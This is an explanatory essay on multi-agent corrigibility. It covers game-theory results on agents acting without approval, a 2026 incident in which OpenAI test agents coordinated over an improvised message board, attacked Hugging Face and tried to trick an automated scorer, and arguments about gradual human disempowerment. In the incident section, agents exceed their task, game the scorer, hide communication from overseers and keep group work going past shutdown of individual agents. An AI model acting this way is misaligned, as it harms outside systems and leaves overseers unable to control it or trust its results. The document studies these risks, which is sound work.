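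If the other agent were off, each agent would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching its campaign, so it would wait. When both are on, the only equilibrium in which each picks a single action is for both to launch without asking. An agent that waits lets the manager choose to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, and launching prevents this. When both launch, the first agent expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

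Unlike the two states, these agents can't rely on a simple agreement to wait. If the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it has a small incentive to break the agreement.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that individual corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it can't affect which is best. But even a small departure from this condition can stop corrigibility from carrying over. In one example, an agent waits unless it expects its action to add more than 0.5. It expects to add 0.4 alone, so it would wait. If acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, it expects to add 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer waits.

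Developers could therefore give agents tasks that affect each other as little as possible, or reward them for waiting together. Agrawal and colleagues leave groups with several principals to future work, but expect such groups to be harder to keep corrigible.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict. In some cases, an agent became more likely to ask for supervision as the person supervising it became less rational, a result that would be difficult to predict by studying one agent alone.

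Anderson points to a case in which safe behaviour by individual agents did not make the group safe. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless individually. An agent that refuses every request it recognises as harmful can still contribute to such a campaign, and a monitor that checks one agent at a time may miss the campaign.

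### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, cooperated when they should have worked alone, which is the opposite of the problem the two states' systems had.

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

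There had been warnings. According to OpenAI, agents began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service during training in May. In late June, a security alert led staff to agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a new way to leave messages.

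METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, sent three investigators to OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, which compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day.

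People could still stop individual agents throughout this period, but they did not know there was a group to stop. Many runs ended at the same time on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents a day later.

Stopping individual agents also didn't necessarily stop the group's work. The agent that started the new board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more computing budget left. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Even if every member of such a group accepts shutdown, the group's work can continue if members pass on what they know before they stop.

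However, the incident doesn't clearly show safe agents forming an unsafe group. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. Anderson notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group seems to have made bad behaviour worse and more effective, but we can't conclude that it corrupted agents that would otherwise have behaved well.

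### Why did agents give up their own tasks?

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents tried to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

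Some experiments that might have helped the group were likely to end the run of the agent that carried them out. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often volunteered for these experiments, while others gave in to pressure. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the results would save hundreds of others. The first agent hesitated because it still had computing budget left, but it appears to have gone ahead.

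Agents often had little to lose by giving up a task. Many believed that the scorer had already disqualified them because they had seen the answer improperly. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to sacrifice its run after reasoning that its prospects might be "already near zero". Another cancelled an experiment because the experiment might have endangered its own task.

Most agents also had a direct interest in what the group was doing. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

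Few agents resisted. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed the plan dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as though the group were the proper authority.

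A group can behave much worse than almost any of its members would alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person will riot even if nobody else does, a second will join if one other person is rioting, a third will join if two others are, and so on, so all 100 riot. If the second person instead waits until two others are rioting, only the first person riots. In both crowds, 99 of the 100 people would behave peacefully by themselves, so testing them individually would give little warning of what the crowd would do.

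Something similar may have happened among OpenAI's agents. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but decided to continue, citing "task impossible, peers doing it".

### Did training teach them to defer?

OpenAI suspects that training contributed, partly because of what it found in a review of past training runs. Its models learn to divide work among several agents, which communicate through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents had improvised their own channels when the tool was unavailable, and training had then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

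This helps explain why the agents communicated but is weaker evidence about why they put the group first. Wijk and colleagues could not resolve this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Models trained to be agreeable may give in when others keep pressing them. They have also read a great deal of human writing about solidarity and self-sacrifice. Or their training may have rewarded groups for reaching a shared goal, even at the expense of one member. The first hypothesis fits the agent that tried to postpone its experiment better than it fits those that volunteered.

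Comparing developers could help explain why agents coordinate without permission. Anderson notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also did so during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, though the incident seems less serious. If Anthropic trains agents to work under other agents, as OpenAI does, that training may explain both cases. If Anthropic doesn't, agents may be learning more generally that working together helps them succeed, which would be harder for developers to correct.

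It is also unclear how well the agents coordinated. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse a huge amount of material, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They warn that it made mistakes and may have exaggerated the coordination or described the agents' motives too charitably, and they cannot rule out that it lied.

Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, argues that a group's coordination tells us little about whether its beliefs are true or its actions authorised. OpenAI's agents coordinated well enough to break into another company, but they did so because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read records of their work to check for cheating.

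People also disagree about how much to infer from the incident. OpenAI calls it an outlier caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In later tests, the setup and instructions it uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise other systems by a factor of more than 100. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both views may be right, since better instructions help only where developers use them, and other companies also give agents difficult tasks and plenty of time.

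All of these agents served one company, about 95 per cent of them ran on the same model, and most aimed to defeat the same scorer. Agents working for rival firms would usually have less reason to help one another, so the incident is only indirect evidence about them.

They would also be giving away something that belonged to their principals. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of finishing its task, and giving up would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. On average, the others would finish three more tasks in total, and the agent that gave up would finish 0.2 fewer. A company that owned all the agents might welcome this if the tasks were legitimate. But if each agent had a different principal, one person would lose a 20 per cent chance of success and get nothing in return. Some agents gave up their users' instructions after a programming-language tournament,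 which suggests that some would accept such a trade.

The incident also complicates the remedy for the two states. Their systems need a way to reassure each other, but OpenAI's agents did harm because they found a way to talk. Restricted channels like those Drexler proposes could allow reassurance while guarding against such harm. For example, a channel could be readable by people and let agents confirm only that they are waiting for approval.

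### Losing control through ordinary business

People could also lose control over many years, without a crisis or an attack. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagines companies that adopt AI tools to help their managers. The tools make such good decisions that companies gradually replace the managers with them, and firms that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, though at first they also provide people with cheap and useful products.

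Eventually, nobody understands the whole system well enough to regulate it. The companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. No company has set out to harm anyone, and shutting one down achieves little because another takes over its business. Critch argues that we should therefore study the process as well as the agents that carry it out.

Competition could cause people to lose control of a group of agents even if each one accepts correction. Suppose ten firms are the same size. Nine require a person to approve every major decision and grow by 10 per cent a year. The tenth tells its agents to decide without waiting for approval, though they may be willing to wait, and grows by 20 per cent a year. After 26 years, the tenth firm is larger than the other nine combined.

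*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, shops need customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can influence them by striking, taking their money elsewhere or refusing to cooperate. If AI systems do most of the work, people may keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of this influence.

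States that get most of their revenue from oil are partial precedents. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, and often pay less attention to what those citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could spend some of their profits lobbying for laws that make it easier to replace people elsewhere.

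People could lose practical control of a group of agents even if every agent remained corrigible, because they could come to depend on the group. For example, a hospital might hand its purchasing to an agent. In the first year, the hospital could switch the agent off and have its staff order medicines by phone. Ten years later, the staff who knew how to do this may have left, and the suppliers may deal only with other agents. The agent would still stop immediately if asked, but stopping it would leave patients without medicines.

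### Could people take control back?

One objection is that people with aligned agents would not let this happen. Agents that understood the danger could warn their principals, explain what the automated companies were doing and help negotiate new rules. On this view, people would lose control only if the agents were misaligned.

Each agent may serve its own principal well while nobody is responsible for the combined result. An agent could warn the owner of one of the nine slower firms that dropping human approval is bad for society, but the owner would still lose market share by keeping it. Aligned agents would nonetheless make it easier to negotiate a rule for all ten firms. The outcome depends largely on whether people ask for such a rule while they can still enforce it.

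Another objection is that people don't need to work to have power. Retired people live on pensions and investments, and they still vote. If people own the automated companies, they could become much richer as those companies grow.

People can become richer and less powerful at the same time. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60. If production grows to 10,000 and people's share falls to 6 per cent, they receive 600. Their income is ten times higher, but automated companies now control nearly all the spending and may be able to outbid them for land or political influence. People who own those companies keep more power, as long as they can still direct them and the state protects their property, while people who own nothing depend on the state for a share.

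A third objection is that a slow process gives people time to respond. Industrialisation brought dangerous factories and polluted rivers, and governments eventually passed laws against both. People might likewise preserve their control by requiring human approval for certain decisions, taxing automated companies or keeping staff who can do essential work without agents.

Factories and governments still depended on workers when those earlier reforms came. People might have less leverage over an automated economy, and the benefits of automation are likely to appear well before its dangers. The gradual disempowerment argument also depends on AI eventually replacing people in nearly every important role. Earlier machines never did this, so history provides only limited evidence either way.

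Even if people lose leverage, institutions could continue to serve them out of habit or because the institutions' agents were designed to do so. But people would then depend on those agents staying well aligned, since they would have few ways to correct them.

Acting early is easier because organisations still have people who can take over from the agents. The hospital could have its staff order medicines without the agent for one week each year, which would show whether it could still manage with the agent switched off. A competitor that skipped the exercise would save money, so a rule for every hospital would be easier to sustain than a voluntary practice.
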